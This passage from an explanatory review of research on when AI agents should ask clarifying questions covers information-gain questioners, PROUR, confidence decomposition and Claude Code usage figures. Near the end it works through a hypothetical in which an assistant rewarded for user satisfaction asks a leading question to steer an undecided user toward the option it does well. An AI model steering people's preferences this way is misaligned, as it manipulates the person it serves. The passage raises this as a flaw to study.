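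The trained assistant was less good at deciding when to stop. In simulations where it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. In the study with real people, it didn't have this choice and kept asking until the person stopped or it reached 15 questions.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a questioner for agents that handle customer requests by using software tools. Its reward for a question is the increase in the probability that the model gives to the customer's true goal, $G$, once it has the answer:

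$$R = \log P(G \mid \text{conversation}, \text{question}, \text{answer}) - \log P(G \mid \text{conversation}).$$

The researchers divide each term by the length of the goal's description so that long goals do not count for more. In their main comparison, agents completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained questioner and 15.4% without one. When they rewarded questions that another language model judged good, agents completed 13.2%, which suggests that questions that look good are not necessarily useful. But the test included only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the three-point gain on the airline tasks is one or two tasks per run. Across five agents, the average improvement was 3.7%.

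An agent should often look up missing information instead of asking the customer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps in similar tasks and found that 89.1% of cases of missing information concerned facts about the world, such as whether a flight had seats, and 10.9% concerned the user. A customer who wants a "later" flight has to say how much later, but the agent can look up her ticket number itself. Their system, PROUR, generates several goals the user might have and works out what it would do for each. If the goals lead to different actions, it asks her. If it would be unsure what to do even if it knew her goal, it checks the world. It completed 28.2% of tasks, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

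PROUR would not ask the woman whether she wants to save space or avoid confusion, since it would delete the same files in either case. Its approach is therefore closer to the value of information than that of a system that tries to learn everything about her goal. But it measures only how much the possible actions differ, not how much harm the wrong one would do. It would be as likely to ask about files that would go to a recycle bin as about files that it would destroy.

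Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts an agent, without additional training, to give two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks for clarification if the second number is high. On shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, it was generally better at identifying the vague ones than agents that gave a single confidence score. Matsnev's measure records whether an agent asked when a request was vague, regardless of how much the missing detail mattered.

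### How often agents in use ask

Laboratories have published little about how often their agents ask questions in ordinary use. Anthropic released figures in February 2026 for Claude Code, its programming assistant, covering about 500,000 sessions, according to a copy of the company's text on MarketNews. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

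Most of these questions are not about what the user meant. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35%), collect diagnostic information (21%) or clarify vague requests (13%). If the same mix applies to the most complex goals, Claude Code asks about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns. The figures do not show whether users found the questions useful, or how often Claude Code should have asked and did not. They also come from other companies' summaries of Anthropic's own study.

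### People who are mistaken, easily led or undecided

Apart from the image study, the experiments on when to ask relied on simulated users, usually language models given a written account of what they want. REVOIR's test on ambiguous questions used a simulated user instructed to treat the account as what it had meant and to answer only from it. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated customer less forthcoming, because the questioner could have earned rewards without learning to ask well if the customer revealed its goal in reply to any vague question.

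Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with people. Nine members of a university read conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them if they had asked the question. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it had rejected. The researchers found that in six of these disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that a simulated user would correct, in which case acting first and waiting for corrections is riskier than it appeared in the test.

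They also tested users who sometimes declined to answer, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's answers were hardly worse, even when most replies were of this kind. But they did not test users who answer wrongly, and so give false information rather than none.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, on average, asking a free question never makes a well-calculated decision worse. The proof assumes that the assistant has the right model of how people answer and that the question changes only what the assistant knows. With the wrong model, the office assistant could ask which reports the woman means, assume her answer is correct when it isn't, and make a permanent mistake.

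| How the woman answers | What the assistant expects | What it gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| She always says what she meant | 9 | 9 |
| She gives the wrong answer one time in ten | 9 | 6 |
| It suggests deleting by date, and she agrees half the time when she meant drafts | 9 | 4.5 |
| It suggests deleting by date, and she always agrees | 9 | 0 |

In the last case, the assistant does what it would have done anyway and also wastes her time. The assistant is now certain that she wants reports deleted by date, although it should still think this only 70% likely. An assistant that allowed for careless agreement would ask an open question instead.

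A person can also give an honest answer that she later regrets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention King Midas, who sincerely wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and would presumably have confirmed the wish if asked. It would have been more useful to ask him about a consequence he had overlooked, such as how he would eat.

The assistance game assumes that the person's reward function does not change. In the image study, people had a photograph to look at, so they always had a definite answer to give. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be uncertain or still developing. The woman may not have thought about which reports she wants to keep. A question might help by prompting her to think about it, but the assistant would be wrong to treat her answer as a preference she already had, since the wording of a question can affect the view she forms.

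If questions can change what people want, an assistant that is rewarded for satisfying them has a reason to steer them. Suppose the woman is undecided, and the assistant never makes mistakes when it deletes by date but picks the wrong files one time in five when it looks for outdated drafts. Deleting by date is then worth 10, and deleting drafts is worth 4 on average. If an open question leads her to choose each option half the time, the assistant can expect 7. If a question that mentions only dates leads her to choose dates nine times in ten, it can expect 9.4. The assistant scores better with the leading question because she is then more likely to want what it does well. This cannot happen in the original game, because nothing the robot does can change her reward function.

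The game also doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the robot still needs a model of the speaker to learn from an answer. If the designers gave it a model in which people always say the opposite of what they want, it would value questions just as highly and ask the same ones. It would then delete the wrong files while being certain they were the right ones.

An assistant could guard against some mistakes by asking about the same thing in two ways, for example by asking the woman which reports to delete and then which to keep. If her answers conflicted, she would be undecided or have misunderstood, and the assistant could leave the files alone. REVOIR would tend to undervalue the first question because it values each question as if the assistant will act right after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this among its limitations, along with the need to test it on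 real users.
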